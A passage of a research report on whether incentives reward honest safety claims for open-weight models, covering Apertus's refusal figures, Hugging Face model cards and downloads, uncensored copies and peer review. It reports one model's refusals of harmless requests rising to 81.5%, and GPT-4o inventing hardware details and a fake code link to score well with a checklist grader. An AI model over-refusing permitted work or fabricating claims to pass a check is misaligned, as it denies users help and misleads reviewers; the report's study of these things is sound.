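The 8B model now complies with only 1.3% of plain harmful requests, down from 16.2%, although 31.5% of human-written jailbreaks still work. Part of the improvement probably comes from general caution. On a set of mostly harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, the 8B model's refusal rate rose from 3.6% after fine-tuning to 81.5% at the end of training, and the 70B model's rose from 2.9% to 67.6%. Xu and colleagues admit that the models now often decline harmless requests, but note that refusing some of these prompts is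 reasonable, so the figures show a trend rather than a true rate of over-refusal.

Progress on made-up answers was mixed. The 8B model declined to answer 87% of questions about things that do not exist, up from 27%. On short factual questions about real things, the 70B model gave false answers 59.6% of the time, up from 54.0%. The UNICC audit, which predates version 1.5, found both problems.

The most useful change may be in testing before release. The team reviewed every candidate model by hand for risks such as help with weapons, and a bad result could block the release. They also tested copies with the refusals removed and gave outside evaluators access to them. Testing these copies suits open weights much better than a refusal score does. The team concluded that Apertus's limited abilities are the main protection against misuse, which is a more modest claim than "trustworthy" and easier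 to defend.

### Public money and open data

The national supercomputing centre supported much of the work with a grant of computing time. EPFL and its partners estimate that the main training run of the first 70B model took about 6 million chip-hours. They have no paid product to protect, which may be why they published a table in which many rivals look safer. But a public project still has to justify its cost. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that fully open models trail others in capability, so the case for Apertus has to rest on openness, languages and compliance. The project's broadest claims are about these three qualities, as one would expect.

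The aim of serving the public could lead to either more or less emphasis on safety. In 2025, the team argued that too much emphasis on safety would make a widely used model less useful, but a year later they released a model that refuses far more often.

Apertus also brings its researchers ordinary academic rewards. *How I Aligned Your Model* cites the first Apertus report as a July 2026 paper at ACL, a leading conference on language processing. In that report, the team lists 17 topics on which members published separate papers, including data opt-outs, memorisation and training methods. None is about testing how models respond to harmful requests. Training a model from scratch gives researchers many other things to publish, though the list doesn't show that the team neglected such tests.

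Open data lets auditors do what open weights alone do not, such as search the training text for benchmark questions, including translated ones. The Apertus team ran this search itself and removed hundreds of translated benchmark problems from the fine-tuning data. Auditors can also compare copies of the model saved at different stages of training, which is how Xu and colleagues found that most of the rise in over-refusal came from preference training.

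Developers cannot always find the cause of a problem, even when they have the data. Apertus 1.5 sometimes claims that another company made it. The team searched its fine-tuning data and found nothing that taught the model to say this. They suspect the model learned it from text written by other models, some of it on the web, but have not confirmed this.

The openness also does not cover the tests that matter most for release. Xu and colleagues keep the criteria for their manual review private because publishing them could help people with bad intentions, and they provide the review itself only on request. Although their reason is good, the public can check where the training text came from but not how the team decided that the model was safe to release.

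## Hugging Face: what model pages say about safety and what draws downloads

Someone who downloads a model sees its Hugging Face page first and may never open the technical report. Nobody has to review what the model's makers write on that page. By early 2026 the site hosted more than 2.6 million public models, so a university group has to compete for attention. Groups would have a reason to use safety language if it brought downloads, and to test their claims if only tested claims did.

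### How a model gets noticed

Visitors can sort models by downloads over the past 30 days or by all-time likes. They can also view a trending list, which *What's documented in AI?* (Liang, Rajani and colleagues, 2024) describes as the models with the most likes in a given period, following the site's own definition in 2023. A like requires a click from a logged-in user, but downloads include automatic requests from software. *Learning From the Best* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) found only a moderate rank correlation, 0.36, between downloads and likes across 66,909 models.

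Tags help people and programs find a model. They record the task it performs, the software that can load it, its licence and its training datasets. One tag links the model to a paper on arXiv, the site where most AI researchers post their work. Another names the model it was adapted from, and *The ATOM Report* (2026) uses this tag to count adapted versions. Developers can also attach a demo that runs in the browser, but neither the tags nor the demo measures safety.

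### Who gets the downloads

A small number of models get most of the downloads. According to *Forecasting Open-Weight AI Model Growth on HuggingFace* (2025), 249 of 714,018 models accounted for 80% of downloads. Erfan, Ryan and Rahman (2026), in *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness*, collected records of 2.9 million models, of which only about 3% had more than 100 downloads. SafeLM's 32 downloads in a month are therefore not unusual, and they are weak evidence of how users react to the words "natively safe".

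Raw download totals are also misleading because software keeps fetching old models that hardly anyone uses. For example, the automated tests for vLLM, a program for running language models, download a small Meta model each time they run. In *Economies of Open Intelligence*, Longpre, Akiki and colleagues (2025) tried to correct for this using Hugging Face's internal logs, which they could access because four of the nine authors work there. They counted at most one download per user per day. For many of their results, they also ignored downloads of models more than a year old, which excludes some real use as well as automated downloads.

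Their data cover 2.2 billion downloads of 851,000 models between June 2020 and August 2025. The shares by type of developer are as follows.

| Developer | Up to 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Companies | 69.2% | 44.9% | 41.7% | 37.0% |
| Individual users | 16.5% | 34.0% | 39.6% | 38.7% |
| Universities | 9.6% | 9.1% | 8.5% | 9.2% |
| Online communities | 0.0% | 7.9% | 3.8% | 9.6% |
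| Non-profits | 4.7% | 4.1% | 6.4% | 5.4% |

Universities have kept a share of about 9%, while companies have lost almost half of theirs. The figures include image, speech and other models, so they don't show how university chatbots are doing. They may also miss some academic work, since a group like LMSYS that publishes under its own name might not count as a university.

Three organisations that mostly convert other people's models into more convenient formats received over 22% of the downloads of models from the latest year. Someone who downloads a converted copy sees the converter's page, which may leave out the original warnings and test results. The share of downloads going to models with openly available training data fell from 79.3% to 39.8%. Most users evidently don't insist on the kind of openness that Apertus offers, though they may have wanted the best new models, whose makers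 kept their data private.

### What the cards say about safety

Estimates of the share of model cards that discuss safety range from about 5% to 75%. The highest comes from *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026), which took the 500 most-downloaded models on 11 January 2026 and searched their cards for terms based on a list of AI risks from NIST, the US standards agency. It reports "safety-specific fields" for 376 models, apparently meaning that at least one term appeared. *AI Transparency Atlas* (Mamirov, Azmain and Wang, 2025) examined 100 cards for a varied set of models and found something about safety evaluation in roughly 65.

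Erfan and colleagues got a much lower figure. They ran an automatic extraction tool on the 97,940 models with more than 100 downloads, and it found a safety risk assessment for 9,555.

The lowest figure is for adapted models. In *Safety Direction Adapter*, Han and Takahashi (2026) gathered 1,253 models adapted from Llama 3.2 1B, a very small Meta model. They kept the 521 whose cards contained certain words about fine-tuning or safety. A language model then classified 60 of those cards as documenting a safety-related aim or measure.

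Two older figures fall in between. In 2022, Liang and colleagues found that 17.4% of 32,111 model cards had a section on limitations. *When Models Meet Users* (2026) cites an analysis that found information about bias for 18% of 159,000 models.

| Study | Models | What counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chae and colleagues | 500 most downloaded | Safety-related terms | 75.2% |
| Mamirov and colleagues | 100 of various kinds | Any mention of safety evaluation | about 65% |
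| Analysis cited in *When Models Meet Users* | 159,000 | Information about bias | 18% |
| Liang and colleagues | 32,111 with a card | A section on limitations | 17.4% |
| Erfan and colleagues | 97,940 with over 100 downloads | A risk assessment that the tool recognised | 9.8% |
| Han and Takahashi | 1,253 made from one small model | A safety aim or measure, according to a language model | 4.8% |

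### Why the figures differ

Much of the gap comes from the choice of models. Even if all 376 popular models with safety terms were also in Erfan and colleagues' sample, they would make up only 0.4% of it, so both figures could be right. Popular models mostly come from large developers that reuse the same text on many cards. Chae and colleagues found that the amount of safety language depended mainly on the developer, with a lot on cards from Meta and Google and little on those for Alibaba's Qwen models. Adapted models often come from individuals who write very little. The share also varies with the base model. Han and Takahashi's method gives 1.8% for models made from a small DeepSeek model, 11.1% for those made from a small Gemma model, and 9.7% for those made from the larger Llama 3.1 8B.

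The studies also counted different things. A sentence warning that the model "may generate harmful content" would probably match a search for safety terms, but it isn't a risk assessment. Chae and colleagues complain that many safety sections contain little else. Their search may also have picked up irrelevant text, because it matched terms for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear risks on 256 of the 500 cards, which seems too many.

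The larger studies err in the other direction, by missing safety content. Erfan and colleagues' tool did not find a single statement of intended use among 97,940 models. That can't be right, because Wu and colleagues checked 18 popular cards and found sections on intended use, limitations, risks or misuse in 12 of them. The tool probably missed many safety assessments too. Han and Takahashi's language model was not run on the cards that the word search had rejected. It may also have counted some cards for the wrong reason. In Han and Takahashi's table of test models, a card announcing that someone has removed the model's refusals counts as having a safety note.

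None of these figures measures what share of cards report safety results that a reader could check. To be checkable, a card would have to name the benchmark, the grader and the number of tries, and give the scores. A word search would probably not distinguish K2 Think's card, which gives safety scores, from SafeLM's, which doesn't.

A linked paper is the closest available marker of an academic release, but an imperfect one because companies also publish papers. Based on Erfan and colleagues' counts, 20.0% of models with a linked paper had a safety assessment, compared with 8.2% of the rest. Researchers may bring habits from academic writing to their model cards, or people who link a paper may also fill in everything else. In the same data, 28.6% of models with a paper, a licence and a named dataset had a safety assessment, compared with 1.3% of models with none of the three.

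### What popular models have in common

Wu and colleagues ran the largest study of popularity, collecting data on 2.67 million models in February 2026. They removed models less than six months old, very small ones, and those with fewer than two likes, which left 66,909. They then compared the top 10% with the bottom 80%, once by downloads and once by likes.

Popular models had longer cards. The median was 451 words for the most-downloaded models and 234 for the others, and the gap for likes was similar. Popular cards also had more sample code, more links to papers and source code, and more often a ready-made citation. These differences are real but modest. For card length, Wu and colleagues report a Cliff's delta of 0.296, which is

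δ = P(popular card is longer) − P(popular card is shorter).

If ties are rare, this means a randomly chosen popular model has a longer card than a randomly chosen unpopular one about 65% of the time.

Combining 26 features predicts popularity better. Given one popular and one unpopular model, a program trained on these features ranked the popular one higher 86% of the time when popularity was measured by downloads and 85% when it was measured by likes. Card length was the most useful feature for predicting both.

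Wu and colleagues did not include safety among the features. They noticed the safety-related sections only when they read the 18 popular cards, and they did not read unpopular cards for comparison. They suggest measuring such sections in future work.

Chae and colleagues found practically no relationship between safety language and downloads. The number of governance-related terms on a model card explained less than 1% of the variation in downloads. But all 500 of their models were already extremely popular, so the result can't show whether safety language helps an unknown model become popular. Counting terms also doesn't measure the quality of the evidence, because a card that repeats vague warnings can contain as many of these terms as one that reports careful tests.

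Wu and colleagues state that their results do not show cause and effect. A well-known lab has both the staff to write a long card and an audience waiting for its next model. Makers may also expand a card after a model becomes popular, because users keep asking questions. In either case, doubling a card's length might not increase downloads.

### An experiment with fuller cards

Liang and colleagues tested the effect of cards directly. They chose 42 fairly popular models whose cards were missing or had at most 100 words. A Hugging Face employee on the team wrote a new card for each, averaging about 600 words and taking about 40 minutes. The team then compared weekly downloads in the three weeks before and after the change with those of 92 similar models whose cards it left alone. The estimated effect is

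(change in models with new cards) − (change in the other models),

where each model's downloads are divided by its own earlier average so that the biggest models do not dominate. Subtracting the second change removes anything that affected both groups, such as a general rise in traffic.

The team added the cards in two batches, a week apart, in November 2022. Downloads of the 16 models in the second batch rose by 29.0% (95% interval: 10.6% to 47.5%), while the comparison models showed no clear change. Downloads of the 26 models in the first batch rose by 2.2%, slightly less than the 2.4% rise for the comparison models.

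Liang and colleagues suggest that the Thanksgiving holiday hid the effect in the first batch. This is not very convincing, because Thanksgiving also fell within the three weeks after the second batch, and the comparison models went through the same holiday. The second batch's interval is also about five times as wide as the first's, so the gains must have varied a lot, and a few models may account for most of the rise. If downloads of the comparison models in the second batch stayed flat, the average effect over all 42 models is about 11%, but that average is not very informative because the two batches' results differ so much.

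The experiment is still the best evidence that a card can affect downloads, but it does not show which part of the card mattered, because the new cards covered training, uses and limitations together. Clear instructions may well have helped more than the warnings. The models also date from before ChatGPT, when few people used the site to find a chatbot. A more useful experiment for this question would add a safety claim to some cards, the same claim with full test results to others, and neither to a third group.

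### Copies that advertise having no safeguards

Some developers instead attract users by removing a model's refusals and posting the result as "uncensored". They can do this because safety training rarely survives deliberate changes to the weights. 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) counted 3,471 such models posted on Hugging Face between January 2024 and early March 2026, plus 8,164 repackaged versions in formats that run on ordinary computers. Not counting repackaged versions, about 89 new models appeared each month until November 2025 and about 338 a month after that. Both kinds together make up only about 0.4% of the public models on the site.

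Most of the copies come from company models such as Llama, Gemma, Mistral and Qwen, including some whose makers took safety seriously. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel report in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* that hundreds of versions of gpt-oss without safeguards have appeared, although OpenAI had delayed the model's release for more safety tests.

Download figures are less reliable than the counts. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025) identified 11,598 uncensored models and gives an average of 15,461 downloads each, or about 179 million in total. But the most popular entry on its list, with 20 million downloads, is Mistral-7B-v0.1, an ordinary base model that many people use as a starting point. The ten most-downloaded entries account for at least 43 million, almost a quarter of the total, so a typical uncensored model has far fewer downloads than the average. The models averaged seven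 likes, and Hugging Face had marked 16.5% of them as unsuitable for some audiences.

The average is also about six times the roughly 2,600 downloads per model in Longpre and colleagues' data. This gap does not show that removing safeguards makes a model more popular. Longpre and colleagues left out repeated downloads, which *Consiglieres in the Shadow* apparently counted, and people tend to modify models that are already in demand. A fair comparison would match each uncensored copy with an ordinary adaptation of the same model released around the same time.

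There is some demand for uncensored models, though. 10a Labs found 1,643 applications on GitHub, a site for sharing code, that use or recommend them. It classified 25% of these applications as explicitly malicious and the rest as ambiguous. Some users probably just want a model that refuses fewer harmless requests. Chatbot Arena's voters also disliked such refusals. A university group whose model refuses a lot may therefore lose some users to uncensored copies, even if its caution is justified.

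### Claims, evidence or neither

Current evidence suggests that Hugging Face does not directly reward safety claims or safety evidence. Its rankings don't take either into account, and among the most popular models, those with more safety language do not get more downloads. A fuller model card may bring a few more users, but assurances lengthen a card just as well as test results do. Assurances take minutes to write, while results can take weeks of testing. A group therefore loses little on the site if it skips the tests and claims its model is safe anyway.

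Few of these studies separate universities from companies. Longpre and colleagues do so for downloads and Wu and colleagues for popularity, but neither measured what model cards say about safety. The studies that did measure it don't report separate figures for universities.

Wu and colleagues found that their program was worst at predicting likes for the roughly 2,400 university models. Even when they trained it on university models alone, it ranked the popular model higher only 77% of the time, compared with 83% to 87% for the other kinds of developer. They suggest that likes for academic models depend more on how visible the paper is or on its authors' reputation. If so, a university group that wants attention on Hugging Face has more reason to work on its paper than on its model card.

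## Peer review and citation: how safety claims are checked and corrected

A model card needs nobody's approval, but a paper has to pass peer review before a major conference will publish it. NeurIPS accepted the papers on circuit breakers and SafeLM. In 2025 its main track accepted 5,290 of 21,575 submissions, or about 25%, according to NeurIPS's *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs* (2025). Reviewers can catch a claim that goes beyond a paper's results, but they are much less likely to notice that the results come from weak tests. Once the paper is out, correction depends on someone publishing a critique that other researchers notice.

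### What authors have to declare

NeurIPS requires a checklist with every submission and rejects papers without one before review. When NeurIPS (2021) introduced the checklist, the organisers said they had drawn on earlier reproducibility checklists and on model cards, in some cases copying the exact wording. The 2026 version has 16 questions, four of which bear directly on safety claims. Authors answer yes, no or not applicable to each question, and NeurIPS publishes the answers for accepted papers.

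| Subject | What NeurIPS asks in 2026 | What a reviewer can check by reading |
|---|---|---|
| Claims | Do the abstract and introduction reflect the paper's contributions and scope, including how far the results generalise? | Whether the abstract matches the tables |
| Limitations | Do the authors point out strong assumptions and narrow tests, such as a few datasets or runs? | Whether they mention any, but not whether they left some out |
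| Broader impacts | Where appropriate, do they discuss possible harms, including harms from a technology that gives wrong results? | Whether the discussion is plausible |
| Safeguards | Does a model with a high risk of misuse come with safeguards, such as usage guidelines or restricted access? | Whether the authors describe some, but not whether they work |

The question on claims covers a fault that several releases share. A reviewer of SafeLM could have asked for the abstract to explain that the 38.8% figure came after mathematics training, but the published abstract still included the figure.

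NeurIPS asks on its guidelines page whether authors have safeguards in place, but the form they fill in asks whether the paper describes them, which is easier to check but demands less. The answers can be very short. *JudgmentBench* (2026) gives only a pointer to an appendix as its justification. *What Survival Benchmarks Don't Tell You* (2026) answers "not applicable" and adds "none of that applies to our paper". Both answers may be correct, but a reviewer learns almost nothing from them.

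None of the 16 questions is about whether the authors tried to break their own safeguard, how many tries they allowed, or whether an outsider tested it. The closest is the question on computing power. Authors should disclose whether the whole project used more computing power than the reported experiments, for instance on failed runs, but they need not say what happened in those runs. A group that tried several graders and reported only one could still answer every question truthfully.

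NeurIPS tries to avoid penalizing authors for honesty. Reviewers may consider the checklist answers, but a "no" is generally not grounds for rejection if the authors justify it. In its handbook, NeurIPS (2026) tells reviewers to reward authors for being open about limitations, though reviewers may not follow this advice.

### What reviewers can verify

In 2025, NeurIPS gave reviewers almost five weeks, from 29 May to 2 July, to review all their assigned papers. Under the 2026 rules, reviewers don't have to read supplementary material, where groups often put their caveats. The TAR team, for example, disclosed in an appendix to its paper (for a different conference) that tampering could leave a broken model.

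Reviewers can't easily test a model either. Authors may upload code and data in a file of up to 100 megabytes, but the weights of an 8-billion-parameter model take up about 16 gigabytes at the usual two bytes per parameter. Authors can link to an anonymous download instead, though the reviewer would still need suitable chips and the time to develop an attack. The Munich researchers who first defeated circuit breakers did so within weeks, but they specialised in that kind of attack and weren't reviewing many other papers at the same time.

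A reviewer can ask the authors to try a stronger attack. In 2025, authors had one week to respond and another for discussion, which left little time to build such an attack. They would also be hoping for the attack to fail.

Anonymous review helps protect unknown groups from prejudice, but it also hides commercial interests. NeurIPS requires a statement of funding and competing interests only in the final version of an accepted paper. Under these rules, reviewers would not learn from a submission like the circuit-breaker paper that nine of its ten authors belonged to a security company.

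The shortage of reviewers is getting worse, at least in natural language processing. The figures below come from *An explanatory letter on the ARR May 2026 cycle* (2026) by ACL Rolling Review, which organises reviewing for the field's main conferences.

| Review cycle | Submissions | Reviewers | Reviews per reviewer, if each paper gets three |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2026 | 10,518 | 8,633 | 3.7 |
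| May 2026 | 17,087 | 10,636 | 4.8 |

In *EMNLP 2025 to include Responsible NLP Checklists as Paper Appendices* (2025), ACL Rolling Review warns that incorrect or misleading checklist answers can lead to rejection without review. It also announces that it will publish the answers for accepted papers, which lets outsiders compare them with the papers.

Review also comes late, so a safety claim may have spread before reviewers reach a decision. NeurIPS allows authors to post papers publicly before and during review, though it may penalise "aggressive advertising". The circuit-breaker paper and models, for instance, came out months before the conference.

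### An automated checklist assistant

Software might check more than a busy reviewer can. Goldberg, Ullah and colleagues tried this with volunteers before the NeurIPS 2024 deadline, in *Usefulness of LLMs as an Author Checklist Assistant for Scientific Papers* (2024). For each of the 15 questions on the conference's checklist, they gave GPT-4 the paper and the authors' answer and justification, and asked it for a score and suggested improvements. Only the authors saw the results. Of the 539 people who signed up, many never used the tool. The others made 234 submissions covering 184 different papers.

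GPT-4 marked between 8 and 13 of the 15 answers in every submission as needing improvement, and at least 12 in more than half of the submissions. Even so, of the 63 authors who completed surveys before and after using the assistant, 70% said they found it useful and 70% said they planned to make changes. Of 52 survey responses that described problems, 20 mentioned inaccuracies and 14 said the tool was too strict.

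In 40 cases, authors submitted the same paper again with a new checklist. They had rewritten at least one justification in 39 of these and changed an answer in 22, usually only one. More than half of the rewritten justifications were at least twice as long as before. Three authors who had said that they did not report error bars now said that they did. Goldberg and colleagues compared the checklists but not the papers, so it is unclear how many authors had improved the research and how many had only reconsidered their answers. In the survey, 14 authors planned to expand their justifications and six planned to add details about experiments, data or computing. At most two mentioned improving their discussion of limitations.

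The team then tested whether someone could fool the assistant. They had a second model, GPT-4o, use the assistant's feedback to rewrite the justifications over three rounds, without changing the papers. They then scored the best version of each justification three more times, which should remove most of the luck in picking the best. Scores rose on 14 of the 15 questions. In some cases GPT-4o had described hardware that the paper did not mention, or made up a placeholder web address for the code, and the assistant gave these justifications full marks. It could have caught the false hardware descriptions because it had the paper's text.

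Both models are now obsolete. A current model would probably catch more false statements, but would also write more convincing ones. Goldberg and colleagues designed the tool to help authors and warn against using it to judge papers without human oversight.

Rerunning experiments is a stronger check than reading about them, and AI agents have made it much easier. Abid's *What We Learned by Reproducing 2,200 papers from ICML* describes a 19-day event in which 1,221 participants used coding agents to check 2,226 papers accepted at ICML 2026, another leading machine-learning conference. An automated judge found at least one verified claim in 51% of the papers and at least one false or contested claim in 23%. Participants fully reproduced 266 papers. Different teams reached conflicting results on 242, so some of the failures may be due to errors by the agents or the judge.

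Reproducing a result also doesn't show that a safeguard works. Qi and colleagues could reproduce RepNoise's published scores and still defeat it with small changes to the attacks. To check safety claims, agents would need to look for new attacks as well as rerun the old ones.

### Why mistakes stay in the record

If someone finds a serious flaw in a published paper, a journal can attach a correction or retract the paper. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) argue that machine-learning conferences mostly leave such decisions to the authors, who rarely withdraw a paper even after admitting a mistake. NeurIPS can revoke a paper's publication status for violations of its code of ethics, but an honest error in a safety test would hardly count as one.

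A researcher who finds a flaw in a published paper has no very good way to report it. One found that a paper had compared a new training method with a badly tuned rival, but he reported this only on Twitter because he thought the field would not value a paper about it. Public comments on a conference's review site have little visibility or authority. Blog posts and social media reach more people, but nobody reviews them, and whoever has more followers may win the dispute. A critic who submits a formal paper may get reviewers who don't care about the original work or who have ties to it.

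Schaeffer and colleagues want major conferences to set up a "Refutations and Critiques" track. Critics would have to support their arguments with evidence, address a central claim and keep a professional tone. The criticized authors would take part in the review, and the conference would link the critique to the original paper. The proposal covers results that are reproducible but misleading, which suits safety claims because many of the problems with them lie in the choice of test or the wording.

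They consider several objections. One is that conferences already publish important critiques, such as an award-winning 2021 paper that questioned years of apparent progress in reinforcement learning. They reply that critiques are often harder to publish than other papers, but admit that their evidence is mostly anecdotal. They give no acceptance rate for critiques, so it is hard to tell whether reviewers treat critics unfairly or reject them about as often as everyone else.

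The track might also attract petty or hostile submissions. The rules on evidence and tone and the right of reply should help, though reviewers would still have to enforce them. Critiques can also be wrong. The researchers who re-tested the image defence "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" first claimed that it was not robust at all, then found errors in their experiments and revised the claim. This is a good reason to review critiques carefully, but it applies equally to critiques on social media, which get no review.

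NeurIPS published *Position: Machine Learning Conferences Should Establish a "Refutations and Critiques" Track* in its 2025 track for position papers. The proposal's supporters have something to gain from it, though that doesn't make the argument wrong. Several have published critiques of other people's work, and they released another, of an ICLR 2025 paper, as a sample submission.

### The nearest thing to a refutations track

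No major conference appears to have adopted the proposal as of late 2026. The closest is a new reproducibility track at NeurIPS 2026, which incorporates the long-running Machine Learning Reproducibility Challenge. NeurIPS's *MLRC 2026* (2026) acknowledges that the field's usual measure, novelty, does not easily reward reproducibility studies, and calls careful failures to reproduce a result "a genuine contribution".

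NeurIPS's *Call for Reproducibility Papers* (2026) describes the reproducibility track as an experiment. The journal TMLR must accept a study before the track can include it, and the study does not become part of the NeurIPS proceedings. The track is limited to re-tests of papers that leading conferences and journals have published since 2025. A new re-test of TAR, which appeared at ICLR 2025, would therefore qualify. The track would exclude a re-test of circuit breakers, which appeared at NeurIPS 2024, or of a model whose makers had published only a technical report and a press release.

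The call covers both rerunning code and testing whether a claim holds in new settings, as much of the work by Qi and colleagues does. But it does not mention linking a critique to the original paper or giving the original authors a formal role, both of which are central to the proposal by Schaeffer and colleagues.

NeurIPS also lets authors submit to its main track under "Negative Results". NeurIPS (2026) does not require these papers to offer a solution, but the result must be surprising and change how the field sees an important question. Auditors could struggle to meet this standard. Outsiders have defeated so many published defences that another failure may surprise nobody, even though users of the affected model would still want to know about it.

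### Who notices a critique

People may not read a critique even if it is published. Chen, Murray and colleagues (2024), in *The origin, consequence, and visibility of criticism in science*, studied more than 3,000 letters that criticised specific papers. The letters came from Nature, Science, PNAS and the Physical Review journals, and well over half were from physics.

For each criticised paper, the team counted how many of the papers citing it also cited the letter criticising it. In the first years after the letter appeared, the share was around 10% for the three general journals, including Nature, and 15% for the physics journals. It then declined. Researchers who cited the letter tended to work on similar topics. This suggests that specialists know about a dispute and people from other fields often don't, though some may have read the letter without citing it.

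Chen and colleagues then matched the criticised papers with others from the same journal and field, published around the same time and with similar citation counts. They found no clear difference in citation growth over the next three years for papers in Nature, Science, PNAS or Physical Review Letters. In the remaining physics journals, citations to criticised papers grew slightly faster, but the difference was barely significant. The criticism had no clear effect on the lead authors' later output or citations either.

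The letters may still have had some effect. They also varied in quality, and only 65% of a PNAS sample that the team checked by hand were valid criticism. But most were probably substantive, and they were unusually prominent critiques in famous journals. A note on a model hub or a workshop paper would probably have even less effect.

One example comes from machine learning. A well-known 2019 paper argued that image classifiers are easy to fool because they rely on real but fragile patterns in the data. When Schaeffer and colleagues compared citations, a critique in the online journal Distill had 2% as many as the original paper. They chose this example to support their case, so it may not be typical. The 2% figure also compares total citations, so it is not equivalent to the 10% and 15% above.

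A similar study of safeguards would measure what share of the papers citing circuit breakers or TAR also cite a re-test. None of these studies covers those papers. The share could well be higher than for the letters, because researchers proposing a new defence need to know which earlier ones failed. But someone choosing a model to download would be more like the distant readers in Chen and colleagues' study. Citations are also an imperfect sign of trust, since Nasr and colleagues cite the circuit-breaker paper while defeating its method.

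### What retraction changes

Retraction is a much stronger signal than a critical letter, and it does seem to reduce citations. Mohasel Arjomandi (2026), in *Do links to retracted papers predict future retractions?*, compared 11,788 retracted biomedical papers with others from the same journals and years. Before retraction, the retracted papers received about 1.3 times as many citations as the others. The ratio fell to 0.66 in the year after retraction and 0.47 the year after that. About one in 200 biomedical papers published from 2000 to 2023 cited a paper retracted in an earlier year.

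Many retracted papers are still cited. In *Officially corrected errors persist in AI training data*, Gracia (2026) found that 53% of a random sample of 397 retracted papers had been cited at least a year after retraction. The median was only one such citation per paper, and a single paper accounted for 637 of the 2,210 citations. Few authors seem to mention the retraction. Mohasel Arjomandi cites an earlier study of biomedical articles in which only 5.4% of passages citing a retracted paper mentioned that it had been retracted.

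Gracia also estimates that peS2o, a collection of scientific papers that developers use to train language models, contains about 12,200 retracted papers. For 79% of a sample of these papers, nothing in the collection mentioned the retraction. The figures need some caution because Gracia co-founded a company that develops related tools and relied on an AI model for most of the checking. If they are roughly right, people who ask a chatbot about a finding may not learn that a journal has retracted the paper behind it.

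These results come mostly from medicine and other sciences, where reasons for retraction include fraud and fake papers. An overstated safety claim is usually a much milder problem, so retraction would often be too harsh. A corrected version of the paper is a better remedy, but the authors have to be willing to publish it. The TAR team published one, while the circuit-breaker team left the refuted figures in place.

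### Are auditors well rewarded?

A more optimistic view, at least for security research, is that exaggerated safety claims attract experts who benefit from exposing them, because breaking a well-known defence is an achievement in itself. ICLR accepted both TAR and the critique of it, and researchers such as Nicholas Carlini have built much of their reputations on defeating other people's defences. NeurIPS also tells reviewers in its general guidelines that insights from evaluating existing methods can be as valuable as a new method.

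Researchers are rewarded unevenly for re-testing safety claims. The best-known re-tests cover many defences at once, or one that had already attracted attention. In 2022, Carlini and two colleagues disputed an award-winning ICML paper on privacy, arguing that its method was no better than a simple alternative. Schaeffer and colleagues cite this critique only as a preprint. If a prominent researcher's reply to a prize-winning paper doesn't become a conference paper, a student's re-test of an obscure model has little chance, though Carlini's team may not have wanted to submit theirs.

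Critics also tend to target prominent work. PNAS papers that drew critical letters ranked, on average, at the journal's 68th percentile for early citations. A little-used model like SafeLM may go years without a serious outside test, in which case a lack of criticism would be weak evidence that its safety claim is true.

An auditor usually gains more from showing that a safeguard fails than from confirming that it works. Published audits therefore probably include too many failures, so readers can't use them to estimate how often university safety claims are wrong. The reproducibility track at NeurIPS could help, since it welcomes confirmations. The ICML event checked papers far more broadly than individual auditors do, but its rewards were smaller. Hugging Face, which hosted the event's page, offered a certificate to everyone with at least one verified report. A certificate may be enough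 to motivate a quick check with a coding agent, but probably not the weeks of work that a serious attack on a new defence can take.
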